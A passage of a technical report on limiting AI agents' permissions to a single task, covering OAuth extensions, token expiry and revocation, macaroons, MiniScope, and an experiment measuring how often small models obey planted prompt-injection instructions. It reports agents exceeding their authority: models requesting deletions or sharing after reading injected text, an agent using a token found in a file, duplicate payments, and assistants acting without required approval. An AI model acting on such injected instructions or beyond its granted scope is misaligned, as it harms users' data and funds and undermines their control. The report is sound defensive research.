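3. The authorisation server checks the request against its fixed policies and returns a short-lived code.
4. The client exchanges the code for a token, using a secret to prove that it made the original request.
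5. The client repeats the call with the token.

The authorisation server never receives the clerk's instruction, so it can't check whether the job needs the scope that the agent requests. It grants any scope that the policy allows that agent to have.

Ordinary scopes are also broad. With `invoices.read` and `mail.send`, the agent can read invoice 1043 and email anyone. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to transfer a quarter of one bank balance to another account. No fixed scope can express that amount, because somebody has to look up the balance first. The paper proposes using the user's task as the authorisation, with no permission left over after the agent has carried it out.

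### The invoice task as a token

Two published extensions to OAuth can match a token much more closely to the invoice task. Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396) let a client replace a broad scope with a structured description of what it wants to do. Token exchange (RFC 8693) lets a client trade one token for another. The client can present the clerk's token along with the agent's and receive a new token that identifies both the clerk and the agent.

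With both extensions, the finance agent's token could contain this. The names are invented, and a real token would give the times as a count of seconds.

```
{
  "sub": "clerk-17",
  "act": { "sub": "finance-agent" },
  "aud": "https://finance.example.com",
  "nbf": "2026-10-07 16:30 UTC",
  "exp": "2026-10-07 17:00 UTC",
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "invoice_total",
    "actions": ["read_invoice", "email_total"],
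    "identifier": "1042",
    "recipient": "accounts@customer.example"
  }]
}
```

The `sub` entry identifies the user whose authority the agent uses, and `act` identifies the agent. The `aud` entry restricts the token to one service, `nbf` is when the token becomes valid, and `exp` is when it expires. The last part specifies one invoice and one recipient. The invoice number and address should come from the finance software, not from the agent.

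The `act` entry also helps enforce the forbidden set D. OAuth scopes only add permissions, so a token can't contain a prohibition. But the finance system can refuse to change bank details whenever a token has an `act` entry, and still let the clerk make the change themselves. Redpanda's platform authorises an agent's requests as the user's own, so it can't distinguish between the two.

The receiving service has to be able to interpret all this. "Recipient" is not a standard field, so the finance system has to define and enforce it. Zhou and Zhang describe how the limit can get lost. The user approves sending one summary to one person, and the policy records this correctly, but the system then issues an ordinary token for sending mail. The mail service checks the token properly but would still deliver the summary to anyone. To prevent this in the invoice task, the operator would need an email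 tool built to read the recipient from the token. Vuppala adds in Biometric Update that neither extension settles what a user may delegate, which is for the organisation to decide.

### Four ways for access to end

Suppose the job takes eight minutes, from 16:30 to 16:38, and the agent has a token that lasts an hour.

| What ends the access | When it ends | What this depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The clock | 17:30 | the service checking the time |
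| One use | when the email goes out | a record of which permissions the agent has used |
| The end of the task | 16:38 | something reporting that the task is over |
| Revocation | when somebody withdraws it | the service finding out |

The token stays valid for 52 minutes after the job finishes, or 87% of its life. A department that runs 200 such jobs over an eight-hour day would have about 22 finished jobs with valid tokens at any moment (200 × 52 ÷ 480). With ten-minute tokens, the average would be below one, but a job that took eleven minutes would fail unless the client could renew its token.

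A single-use permission suits the email better than one with a deadline, because it prevents repeats. Vuppala describes a hypothetical employee, Emily, who wants access to a dashboard. Her confirmation lets the agent submit one specific request once, and it expires if unused. If the reply gets lost and the agent submits the identical request again, the system returns the original tracking number without creating anything new. The system that receives the request has to record that the permission was used, because using a token doesn't change it.

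For access to end with the task, some component has to detect that the task has ended. Auth0's *Intent, Not Just Permissions* shows one way to do this with the company's authorisation service. When a task starts, the application writes one record that assigns the agent to the task, one that names the user, and one that gives the task a tool. It deletes these records when the task ends. Auth0 warns that if the deletion fails, the access continues, so an expiry time is still necessary.

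Another weakness of the published code is that it checks whether the agent may call a tool, but not for which task. An agent with two tasks open can use the tools of either while working on the other, and if the application fails to delete a record, the agent can use that record's tool in every later task. An operator could fix this by giving each task its own agent identity.

### Tokens that outlive their withdrawal

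Many access tokens are self-contained. The authorisation server signs the token, and the finance system verifies the signature and expiry time by itself. This is fast, and it works even when the authorisation server is down, but the finance system can't detect a revocation. If the clerk cancels the job at 16:35, the authorisation server can refuse to issue more tokens, but the finance system keeps accepting the old one until it expires at 17:30.

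The alternative is a live check, called introspection, in which the service sends each token to the authorisation server to learn whether it is still valid. The cost depends on how many calls the agent makes. For an eight-minute job with 40 evenly spaced tool calls, the trade-off would look like this:

| Arrangement | Longest delay after a revocation | Requests to the authorisation server |
|---|---|---|
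| One-hour token, no live check | 60 minutes | 1 |
| Five-minute tokens, no live check | 5 minutes | 2 |
| One-hour token, live check remembered for a minute | 1 minute | about 9 |
| One-hour token, live check on every call | almost none | 41 |

The extra requests also slow each call slightly, but dependence on another service is usually the bigger problem. If the authorisation server doesn't respond, the finance system must either refuse all work or accept tokens it can't check. Kubernetes gives operators the same choice for when an external authoriser fails. It seems sensible here to combine short-lived, self-contained tokens for reading invoices with a live check before each email.

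### Matching scopes to the user's request

A short-lived token can still have the wrong scopes. El Helou and colleagues at Cisco try to prevent this at the authorisation server. A trusted proxy between the user and the agent keeps a copy of the user's request. All the agent's token requests go through the proxy, which attaches that copy. The authorisation server then compares the requested scopes with the user's request and issues a token only for the scopes that match.

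They tested two ways to make the comparison. In the first, a language model writes a description of the ideal tool for the task, and the server finds the available tool whose description is closest in meaning. It approves the agent's request only if the agent asked for that tool and the two descriptions are similar enough. In the second, the server gives GPT-4o the task and one requested tool, and the model decides whether the tool is suitable.

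For test data, they collected the tools of 12 public MCP servers and had GPT-4o write tasks that needed one, two or three of them without naming them. They added wrong requests by picking other tools at random, mostly from the same server. The first method approved only 55% of the tools that single-tool tasks needed. The second did much better on those tasks but got worse as tasks grew:

| Tools the task needs | Needed tools that GPT-4o approved | Approvals that were correct |
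|---|---|---|
| One | 99% | 93% |
| Two | 82% | 89% |
| Three | 57% | 81% |

An agent usually needs all its tools to finish a task. If each of three tools has a 57% chance of approval, all three are approved only about 19% of the time (0.57³), and at least one is denied the other 81%. El Helou and colleagues report a similar result, with the under-scoping rate reaching 78% on three-tool tasks. On a public dataset whose tasks mention their tools more openly, GPT-4o approved 86% of the needed tools even when a task required three.

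A current model would probably do better than GPT-4o, but the design may also explain some of the errors, because the model judges each tool separately. A tool that looks up a customer's address has no obvious connection to "send the total of invoice 1042" unless the model also knows that an email comes next. Judging all the tools together might help. El Helou and colleagues concede that the wrong requests were easier to detect than an attacker's would be, because nobody chose them to look plausible.

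One paper describes a design in which permissions end automatically with the task. Its proxy can then invalidate the request's identifier, which prevents further token requests. A self-contained token that the agent already has would still work until it expired.

### Choosing scopes for a plan

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) bases permissions on the agent's plan instead of the user's words. The agent submits the tool calls it intends to make, and ordinary code finds the smallest set of scopes that covers them. The user then approves or refuses any scope the agent doesn't already have.

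The code needs to know which scopes are broader than others. Zhu and colleagues take this from the services' public documentation, which lists the methods that each scope permits. If every method under scope A is also under scope B, then B is broader. Many methods appear under several scopes, including 24 of the 37 in Google Calendar, so picking the narrowest scope for each call separately doesn't always give the best combination. MiniScope solves an integer program instead:

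minimise Σ cost(v) · x_v, where x_v is 1 if MiniScope selects scope v and 0 if it doesn't,

subject to the condition that at least one selected scope covers each planned call. The cost of a scope is the number of methods it permits.

Suppose the finance agent plans to read an invoice, look up the customer's address and send an email, and the services offer these invented scopes:

| Scope | Methods it permits | Covers |
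|---|---|---|
| `invoices.read` | 3 | the invoice |
| `customers.read` | 3 | the address |
| `finance.read` | 20 | the invoice and the address |
| `mail.send` | 1 | the email |
| `mail.full` | 12 | the email |

The lowest-scoring combination is `invoices.read`, `customers.read` and `mail.send`, with a total score of 7. The agent can still read every invoice and email anyone, because no narrower scopes are available.

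Counting a scope's methods is a crude way to measure its risk. A scope with one method that deletes a database is rated less risky than a scope with three methods that read invoices. The count also doesn't reflect whose data a method reaches, so MiniScope treats two Google Calendar scopes as equivalent although one covers public events and the other covers the user's own. And because the program adds up the counts for the selected scopes, it counts a method twice if two of them share it. It can therefore select one scope with five methods over two scopes with three each, even when those two together permit only four different methods. Zhu and colleagues say that developers can substitute another cost model. Xu points out that they don't discuss whether the lowest-scoring set of scopes is unique.

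#### MiniScope's results

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox, using requests written by a language model. They compared it with language models that received the same plan and list of scopes. Proprietary models such as GPT-5 matched MiniScope's answer for 70–83% of requests, and two open models did so for 20–34%. When a plan involved several services, GPT-5's scopes permitted on average 1.12 times as many methods as MiniScope's, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's permitted 1.49 times as many. They judged the answers by MiniScope's own measure of which scopes are best, so the results show that code solves this well-defined problem more reliably than a model does, but not that every other answer was less safe.

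Choosing scopes with code was also much faster than having GPT-5 choose them. Jobs across several services took 4.91 seconds without any control, 5.23 with MiniScope and 20.50 with GPT-5, excluding the time users would spend on approvals.

The most useful finding concerns the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services. Zhu and colleagues compared the scopes that each connector requested with those its advertised functions needed, and found six that requested too much:

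| Connector | Methods permitted | Methods permitted by the smallest sufficient scopes |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude, Google storage | 45 | 27 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

ChatGPT's Gmail and calendar connectors were advertised only for reading, but their scopes also allowed changes and deletions. Both companies may have changed their connectors since 2025. Before installing any connector, an operator could compare its advertised functions with its scopes, without adopting the rest of MiniScope.

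#### What the user has to approve

When MiniScope requests a permission, the user can allow it once, allow it for the session, always allow it, or deny it. The agent receives a session token that works only through MiniScope, which keeps the user's real credentials. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks the agent to reply to an email, and the email contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, so MiniScope requests full access to Gmail, and the user has a chance to notice that this is far more access than a reply needs.

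In simulations of three months of Gmail use, simulated users had to confirm something for 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. At the upper end, approval fatigue seems likely, and if users choose "always allow", the task's permissions become standing access.

A malicious plan can still run with only the scopes it needs, so MiniScope depends on the user to recognise that a plan is malicious. It also can't stop an injected action that fits within scopes the user has already approved. El Helou and colleagues' server compares scopes with the user's own request, so it could detect some plans that stray from that request, but it would also refuse much legitimate work. Nobody seems to have tested the two systems together.

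### Passing on less than one has

An agent may hand part of its job to a helper agent, which then needs authority of its own. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft, uses the term attenuation for limiting a delegate to part of the delegator's authority. *Bounded Agents* (2026) defines it mathematically. A scope S = (R, A, D, X) consists of permitted resources, action types and data classes, plus a set X of forbidden combinations of actions. (These letters differ from the ones in A(t).) Delegation combines two scopes:

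S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

A helper gets only the permissions that are in both the agent's scope and the scope the helper requests, and every prohibition in either scope applies to it. If the finance agent may read and email invoice 1042, and a helper requests permission to read invoices 1042 and 1043, the helper may read invoice 1042 and do nothing else.

With ordinary OAuth, the parent has to get the narrower token from the authorisation server, for example by token exchange, and the server's policy decides whether it really is narrower. Macaroons, a kind of token that researchers at Google and elsewhere introduced in 2014, let the parent narrow a token by itself. They rely on a keyed hash H, a function that anyone with the key can calculate but nobody can feasibly run backwards. The finance system has a secret key K and builds the token in steps:

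1. s₀ = H(K, token identifier)
2. s₁ = H(s₀, "invoice = 1042")
3. s₂ = H(s₁, "time before 17:00")

The agent receives the identifier, the two conditions and s₂, but not K, s₀ or s₁. To give a helper ten minutes of read-only access at 16:30, it adds two conditions:

4. s₃ = H(s₂, "action = read")
5. s₄ = H(s₃, "time before 16:40")

The helper receives all four conditions and s₄. To use the token after 16:40, it would have to remove the last condition and supply s₃, which it can't work out from s₄. Adding "time before 18:00" wouldn't help either, because the finance system requires every condition to hold. When the helper makes a call, the finance system recalculates the chain from K and compares the result with s₄. Every copy of the token has the same identifier, so the finance system can cancel the parent's and the helper's access together by refusing that identifier.

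*Overlaying Governance* (2026) notes that attenuation requires a way to tell which of two scopes is narrower, and that this ordering differs between domains. Scope names are a poor guide to the ordering. For example, Zhu and colleagues found that `Mail.Read` in Microsoft's Outlook isn't part of `Mail.ReadWrite`, although it appears to be. Macaroons avoid the comparison because adding a condition can never widen access, though the service still has to understand each condition.

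Attenuation doesn't limit what several helpers do in total. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that is allowed to buy one item and tells two helpers to buy one each. Each helper stays within its own limit, but the user gets two items. To prevent this, the helpers have to reserve their share of a common allowance before they act, and the system must check and reduce the allowance in a single step so that they can't both reserve the last item.

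### OAuth in MCP and the drafts

MCP bases its authorisation on OAuth 2.1, a revision of OAuth that makes some security measures compulsory, such as the secret that protects the code exchange. El Helou and colleagues listed OAuth 2.1 in October 2025 as a work in progress at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards. Authorisation was optional in MCP's 2025 specifications, but if a server uses it, the client must request a token specifically for that server, and the server may not pass the token to another service.

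These rules help against confused deputies, but they don't limit access to a particular task. Zhou and Zhang classify MCP's authorisation as a standard for authenticating endpoints with coarse scopes. To limit an agent to invoice 1042, an MCP server must define that limit itself. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) identifies another gap. A permitted call can return a new resource that nobody considered when granting access. For example, the finance system might return a link to a shared folder that anyone with the link can open.

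| Document | Status | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange (RFC 8693) | published, 2020 | a token that can identify both user and agent |
| Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396) | published, 2023 | structured permissions |
| OAuth 2.1 | IETF draft, as of late 2025 | stricter basic rules |
| Identity Assertion Authorization Grant | IETF draft, as of late 2025 | control by the company's identity provider over connections between applications |
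| On-Behalf-Of User Authorization for AI Agents | individual draft, 2025 | the user's consent to a particular agent |

The last three are IETF drafts, which anyone can submit and which lapse after six months unless somebody renews them, so operators shouldn't treat them as settled. Okta's Cross App Access builds on the identity assertion draft. El Helou and colleagues object that it still doesn't compare the agent's request with the user's original instruction. The two published extensions are already enough to write the invoice task as a token, but services have to support them and define their own fields.

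### Work that outlasts its token

If the finance agent is still working at 17:05, refusing the email is correct because the clerk set a deadline. But a job that reconciles 2,000 invoices might take three hours, and the user may not know this beforehand. An operator could issue a three-hour token, but a stolen copy would work just as long.

The usual solution is a refresh token, a second credential that the client exchanges for new access tokens without involving the user. The short expiry then limits the damage from a stolen access token but doesn't limit the agent. With five-minute access tokens and a refresh token that lasts 30 days, the agent has 30 days of access. To keep the original deadline t₁, the authorisation server can give a token issued at time t this expiry:

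min(t + 5 minutes, t₁)

The host should keep the refresh token where the agent can't access it. Before each renewal, the host should also confirm that the task is still open and that the user still has the necessary rights. Vuppala's workflow makes a similar check when approval takes time. If the requester has moved off the account since making the request, the workflow pauses for review even though the approver has agreed.

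A three-hour job with five-minute tokens needs 36 of them, too many for a person to approve one by one. It makes more sense to ask for approval again when the job passes its deadline or needs a new scope. For agents that work in the background, Auth0 recommends a method called CIBA, which sends the request to the user's phone and waits for an answer, which may not come until morning if the agent is working overnight.

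### Actions already under way

Suppose the agent submits the email at 16:58, the mail service queues it until 17:10, and the clerk withdraws permission at 17:02. Revoking the agent's token doesn't cancel the email, since the agent has finished with it and the mail service is now acting on its own. What the clerk can still achieve depends on how far the email has got:

| State of the email at 17:02 | What can still prevent delivery |
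|---|---|
| The agent hasn't submitted it | refusing the agent's call |
| It is in the queue | cancelling it, or checking permission again before sending |
| The connection timed out and nobody knows | finding out from the mail service, then cancelling if possible |
| The customer has received it | nothing |

The service can store a reference to the original grant with each queued message and check the grant immediately before sending. The operator then has to decide whether the deadline applies to delivery or only to the agent's request. If it applies to delivery, an email submitted at 16:58 should not go out at 17:10, even if nobody withdrew the grant. Otherwise, the email may go out.

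Timeouts are harder because the agent doesn't know whether the email went out, and a second attempt might send it twice. Services commonly recognise a repeat by an identifier that stays the same across attempts. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may respond to a timeout by changing its plan. It might reword the message or switch tools, and the new attempt would then have a different identifier. The host can reduce the risk by assigning the identifier to the task rather than to each call, as long as every tool that can send the email checks it.

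With a shared allowance, the system also has to decide whether an attempt with an unknown outcome counts against it. Releasing the allowance risks a second purchase, while holding it could block legitimate work indefinitely. For purchases and payments, it is usually better to hold the allowance until the service confirms the outcome.

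## An experiment on task-scoped credentials

If the finance agent's token covers only invoice 1042, a planted instruction shouldn't be able to affect any other record, even if the model obeys it. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, tested this with small open models and simulated services. The services executed no out-of-scope request under any scoped credential. That result follows almost directly from the design, so the experiment is more useful for how it separates a model's bad choice from the effect of that choice.

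### A bad choice and its effect

In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to summarise `report.txt` without changing any file. The text the assistant retrieves includes an instruction to delete the file, and the model requests the deletion. The request falls outside the user's task, but `report.txt` is deleted only if the service that receives the request carries it out.

Many evaluations report only whether the whole attack succeeded, but Hagverdiyev defines the two events separately. A request q consists of an action, a resource and any other arguments. I_t is the set of requests that task t permits, like the task scope T in the invoice task, and p is the policy that the service applies.

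- Compromise: C(q, t) = 1 if q is not in I_t, and 0 otherwise.
- Harmful execution: H(q, p, t) = 1 if C(q, t) = 1 and the service executes q under policy p, and 0 otherwise.

Only the definition of H includes the policy, so a narrower token can reduce H but can't change C for the same request. C was 1 for the deletion request. The service deleted the file when given a broad token, so H was also 1. It refused when the token permitted only reading `report.txt`, so H was 0.

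"Compromise" is a strong word for some of what C counts. In another scenario, the planted text told Llama 3.1 8B to share a calendar called `project` with an attacker. The model instead asked to list the events in `project-1`, a calendar that didn't exist. This looks more like a mistake than obedience to an attacker, but the request was outside the task's scope, so C was 1.

### One request under four policies

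A model can respond differently each time it receives the same prompt. If every policy had its own run, one might look safer only because the model happened to make a harmless request that time. Paired replay avoids this by testing every policy on the same request:

1. The model receives the user's task and the list of tools, and requests the material it needs.
2. The service returns the material along with the planted instruction.
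3. The model makes its next request, and the test program freezes the action, resource and arguments.
4. The program restores the same starting state before each test and submits the frozen request under each of the four policies.
5. If a policy refuses the request, the model learns of the refusal and makes one more decision.

Without the reset in step 4, a deletion under the broad token would leave no file for the next policy to protect. The decisions in step 5 are not paired, because each policy's response can change what the model does next.

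| Policy | Limits actions and resources | Requires the sender's private key | What makes the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad token | no | no | the service |
| Scoped token | yes | no | the service |
| Scoped token bound to its sender | yes | yes | the service |
| External policy engine | yes | no | Open Policy Agent, a separate program |

The 128 scenarios cover files, calendars, mail and payments. Each domain has four kinds of attack (destroying data, disclosing it, causing an external side effect and gaining more authority), with eight variations of each. Hagverdiyev ran every scenario ten times on each of five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Of the 6,400 attacked runs, seven never reached the planted text and 19 reached it but produced an invalid decision, which left 6,374 valid ones.

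### What the services carried out

| Model | Out-of-scope choices | Executed under the broad token | Executed, as a share of valid decisions | Executed under any scoped policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 636 | 454 | 35.5% | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 522 | 484 | 37.8% | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 629 | 465 | 36.7% | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 154 | 133 | 10.4% | 0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 113 | 113 | 8.9% | 0 |
| Total | 2,054 | 1,649 | 25.9% | 0 |

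Ten runs of the same scenario resemble each other, so the percentages are less precise than they would be with thousands of independent runs. For Llama 3.1, the 95% interval is 30.5% to 45.9%.

The remaining 405 out-of-scope requests failed even under the broad token, as the request for the missing calendar did, so crediting the scoped token with preventing all 2,054 would overstate its benefit by about a quarter. Gemma made out-of-scope requests more often than Llama 3.1, but fewer of them ran. An evaluation that reported only executed attacks would wrongly suggest that Llama 3.1 strays more.

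### After a refusal

None of the decisions that followed a refusal led to a harmful execution. Hagverdiyev also counted "safe continuations", in which the model either made a permitted request that succeeded or used no tool. With the ordinary scoped token, the rates were:

| Model | Safe continuations after a refusal |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 113 of 113 (100%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 595 of 636 (94%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 484 of 522 (93%) |
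| Llama 3.2 3B | 491 of 629 (78%) |
| Mistral 7B | 83 of 154 (54%) |

The other two scoped policies gave similar rates. These figures don't measure how many users got what they asked for, because an agent that gives up counts as continuing safely. For instance, after the deletion of `report.txt` was refused, the model used no tool, and the test didn't check whether it wrote the summary. The original plan was to measure safe completion of the task, but the finished program never scored the final answers.

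Median request times, depending on the model, were 2.00 to 2.10 milliseconds with the broad token, 1.85 to 2.03 with the scoped token, 1.31 to 1.76 with the sender-bound token and 14.41 to 24.42 with the external engine. Sender binding requires extra work, but its times were misleadingly low because the service checked the scope before the sender's proof, and refusing a request takes less work than completing one. Hagverdiyev warns against treating these figures as the time authorisation adds. Even the slowest would be barely noticeable in a task that takes an agent several seconds.

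### Why sender binding added nothing here

An ordinary access token works for anyone who has a copy. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) specifies a way to bind a token to a private key. The client signs a fresh proof for each request, so a thief needs the key as well as the token.

No one stole a token in the 128 scenarios. The rightful client sent every bad request and signed it with the correct key, so sender binding gave the service no further reason to refuse. Fett and colleagues describe a similar limit in web browsers, where malicious code running inside an application can use the application's key, and they say DPoP can't prevent this. The DPoP proof also doesn't cover the body of a request, so it wouldn't reveal that a model had put the wrong total in an email.

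In separate tests, the sender-bound version refused a stolen token presented without its key, along with several other kinds of forgery and replay. At PocketOS, the agent used a token it had found in a file. If that token had been sender-bound, it would have been useless unless the agent could also use the key.

The external engine provided no extra protection against these attacks either, because it applied the same scope as the service. It could still help an organisation manage the rules for many services in one place.

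### Why the scoped policies recorded zero

A researcher wrote the list of permitted actions and resources for each scenario by hand. The same list determined both which requests were out of scope and what the scoped token permitted. Under the scoped token, the service executes a request q only if q is in I_t, but H counts q only if it is *not* in I_t. No request can meet both conditions, so H must be zero for every model and attack unless the service has a bug.

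Hagverdiyev calls zero the expected result of enforcing the boundary correctly. The service refused no permitted requests for the same reason. The two results show that the code enforced the list, but they provide little information about how an operator would obtain a correct list.

*CreepScope* (2026) also replays identical requests, but to compare different permission durations. The attacker's target stayed reachable in every adversarial case when permissions persisted, and in none when each permission lasted one step. Here, too, the choice of rule largely determines the outcome in advance.

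Pairing also has no statistical advantage here, because the outcome under the scoped token is always zero. Let X be the outcome under the broad token and Y the outcome under the scoped one. Pairing reduces the noise in X − Y when the two vary together, but Y never varies, so Var(X − Y) = Var(X) with or without pairing. In simulated evaluations that drew on the recorded decisions, the average errors with and without pairing differed by less than 0.02 percentage points.

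Imperfect scopes would make paired replay much more informative. Suppose a classifier reads the clerk's request and permits email to any address, though the task needs only the customer's. A planted request to email an attacker would go through, and H would be 1. If the classifier instead left out the email permission, the service would block legitimate work. The data released with the experiment includes the models' raw decisions, so researchers could replay them under predicted scopes and count both kinds of error without running the agents again.

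### Six tasks from AgentDojo

Hagverdiyev also tried the broad and scoped policies on three banking tasks and three calendar tasks from AgentDojo, using only Llama 3.2 3B. The scopes were again written by hand, and the planted text was new. Each figure below is out of 24 runs:

| Measure | Broad policy | Scoped policy |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without an attack | 9 | 9 |
| Tasks completed under attack | 5 | 6 |
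| Attacked runs that reached the planted text | 15 | 17 |
| Attacks that AgentDojo flagged as successful | 11 | 0 |

The scoped policy had no visible effect on task completion, but the model completed too few tasks for the test to detect a moderate effect. Of the 96 runs, 32 ended in an invalid decision, often because the model invented a field or formatted a list wrongly. The agent never reached the planted text in the refund task, and it never completed the refund or the rent adjustment.

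Siu, He and colleagues (2026) warn in *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* that an agent can appear secure because it lacks the ability to carry out an attack. For this reason, the absence of flags in the refund task is no evidence of protection. The flags are also imperfect, since one of AgentDojo's banking checks can report success for a transfer to the attacker without checking whether the agent disclosed what the attacker wanted. The extension shows that the boundary also works in software that other researchers built, but it covers only six chosen tasks, so it can't support a general success rate.

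### Inferring the scope from the request

Noyan's gate left 23% of tasks without a permission they needed, so the scopes a company would predict are much less reliable than the ones in this experiment. *Beyond OAuth* comes closer to testing inferred scopes. In its system, PAuth, each service uses a language model to translate the user's task into code, then derives the exact calls to expect from that code. Some values in those calls can be formulas, and the service uses signed results from earlier calls to check that the agent used the right number.

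PAuth authorised 71 of 100 tasks without asking the user anything, and all 100 after the researchers made the vague ones specific. In one original task, the agent had to add a new colleague to the "necessary channels" on Slack. The revised version included her name and email address and listed two channels. Much of the difficulty of inferring a scope is in working out such details, which a person supplied here.

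*Beyond OAuth* also reports that PAuth blocked all 634 adversarial calls, including some with changed amounts or recipients that ordinary OAuth scopes would have allowed. A call counted as blocked if the service asked the user for permission, so the final result would depend on whether the user read the prompt. The evaluation didn't include human users.

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) compares authorisation methods while keeping the model and tasks the same. This design suits the problem, though the tasks are limited to repairing small Python projects. In one condition, the system generates a policy from the task description before the agent reads any untrusted text.

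Even people can disagree about the right scope. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) scores unauthorised changes separately from task success. For the same agent behaviour, it found a violation rate of 15.2% under the default policy, but 7.6% when counting only changes visible outside the organisation. Hagverdiyev's count of 2,054 similarly depends on where the researcher drew each boundary.

### Harm within a correct scope

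A scope that lists permitted actions and resources doesn't limit what an agent writes in an email or how often it sends one. Siu and colleagues treat such lists as the coarsest way to check whether an action serves the user's task. A list of only the permitted tools is coarser still. Debenedetti and colleagues report that in 17% of AgentDojo's original test cases, the tools needed for the user's task are also enough to carry out the attack. Limiting the resources as well would stop some of those attacks, but not one that only changes the content of a permitted message.

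During development, one of Hagverdiyev's agents made a legitimate payment twice, and the scope permitted both. A later trial added a limit on the number of payments, but no agent reached it, so the trial didn't show whether the limit would help.

Agents may often repeat an action when they can't tell whether the first attempt worked. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) created this uncertainty in 10,152 runs and found that agents frequently proposed an equivalent action again. Single-use tokens don't prevent a double payment if the server issues a new token for the second attempt. The paper's system, CapLease, therefore links the permission to the user's original confirmation and records how many uses remain. An ordinary server-side ledger with the same records gave equal protection. With either design, a payment could still go through twice after a crash unless the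 payment service recognises repeated requests.

### Stronger models

Hagverdiyev also ran two newer hosted models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. After reading planted text, Luna made 253 valid decisions and Muse Spark made 234, none of them out of scope. The policies had nothing to stop, so these runs provide no evidence about how well the policies work with such models. The Muse runs were also incomplete because they stopped early when a response exceeded the token limit.

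The planted instructions were simple, often just a sentence claiming to come from the system. In the test Anthropic commissioned, some prompt injections succeeded against Sol, another GPT-5.6 model. Luna might resist attacks better than Sol, but the two tests used different attacks and tasks, so it isn't safe to assume that.

Newer models can also exceed their authority because a request is unclear. *Task Success Is Not Enough* found an externally visible violation rate of 27.3% on ambiguous tasks, compared with 2.0% on tasks with other kinds of traps. Across tasks, the rate was 14.4% for Qwen 3.5 Plus and 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Hagverdiyev's example tasks were much clearer and gave explicit instructions, such as not to modify any file. Ambiguous requests would be a harder test of task-scoped credentials, because the person or program that writes the scope has to resolve the same ambiguity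 as the agent.

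## How far these permissions are used

Product documentation shows which controls are available, counts of configuration files show how often operators set them up, and tests of those files show whether the controls block what they should. For example, the supplier of the finance system may add a way to forbid changes to bank details that no customer switches on. A customer may also apply the prohibition to the wrong tool, so that an agent can still change the details.

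### What three company platforms offer

Solace Agent Mesh is a platform for running a company's agents. Databricks' Unity Catalog controls access to company data. ServiceNow sells software for internal requests and workflows, which now includes agents. The table draws on Solace's *RBAC Reference*, Databricks' *ABAC DENY policies (Beta)* and ServiceNow's *Deny-by-default ACL configuration*. The access rules in these documents don't limit access by task or set an expiry time, though other parts of the products may.

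| Platform | Explicit deny | Task scope | Expiry of a grant | Date and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solace Agent Mesh | no, roles only add permissions | none described; roles cover one agent or all of them | none described | November 2026 |
| Databricks Unity Catalog | yes, but only against managing access | none described; rules depend on tags attached to the data | none described | September 2026, in beta |
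| ServiceNow | yes, but not in its agent builder | none described; rules depend on the user who starts the agent | none described | May 2026 |

In Solace, the right to call an agent includes nearly all of that agent's built-in tools. A custom tool can require a separate permission, so an operator could create one for changing bank details and leave it out of every role. But a role with a wildcard could still grant it. Solace's sample role for analysts includes `tool:*:*`, which would cover any permission whose name begins with `tool`. Solace also checks whether a user may run a workflow, but doesn't check the user's rights again when the workflow calls its agents. The workflow can therefore give the user access to an agent they couldn't call directly.

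A Databricks DENY rule overrides every grant, including the rights that come with owning a table. The rule can exempt named users or groups, and the top administrators are always exempt. But it can deny only one privilege, managing access, which includes sharing a table or changing its owner. If the customers' bank details were in a Databricks table, a DENY rule could stop the agent from granting others access to the table, but not from reading or changing it. Databricks warns that data can still be shared in other ways. For example, an agent that is allowed to read the table and create new ones can copy the data into a new table.

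ServiceNow has two kinds of access rule. An "allow if" rule grants access when a user meets any of its conditions, and doesn't stop other rules from granting access. A "deny unless" rule requires the user to meet every condition, and no other rule can override it. People who build agents in ServiceNow can create only "allow if" rules in its AI Agent Studio. To add a "deny unless" rule, someone has to edit a separate table of access rules.

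ServiceNow also shows how a safer setting can exist without protecting most customers. Its access rules for agents allowed access by default when they were introduced. ServiceNow has since changed the default to deny, but only on freshly reset installations. Other installations keep the old wildcard rules, which let existing agents keep running, until an administrator replaces them. The Studio warns about agents that have no rule of their own.

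Of the products described earlier, Amazon's AgentCore comes closest to A(t), because its Cedar rules can forbid an action and can check a call's arguments and the time.

### What users of five assistants could change

For *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), Michael and Roesner examined the permission settings of five assistants from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. They gave each assistant tasks to see whether the settings worked.

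| Assistant | What the user could set | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | It created an email draft without asking, although the setting was "Needs approval" |
| Claude Cowork, a desktop agent | Access to a folder | The user couldn't withdraw the access from a session that already had it |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Approval or refusal of each action | The user couldn't approve anything in advance |
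| ChatGPT, agent mode | Nothing for the remote browser it controls | It opened Gmail, which needed permission elsewhere in ChatGPT |
| Codex | Approval of actions, or automatic review by a model | Automatic review covered every tool in the session or none |

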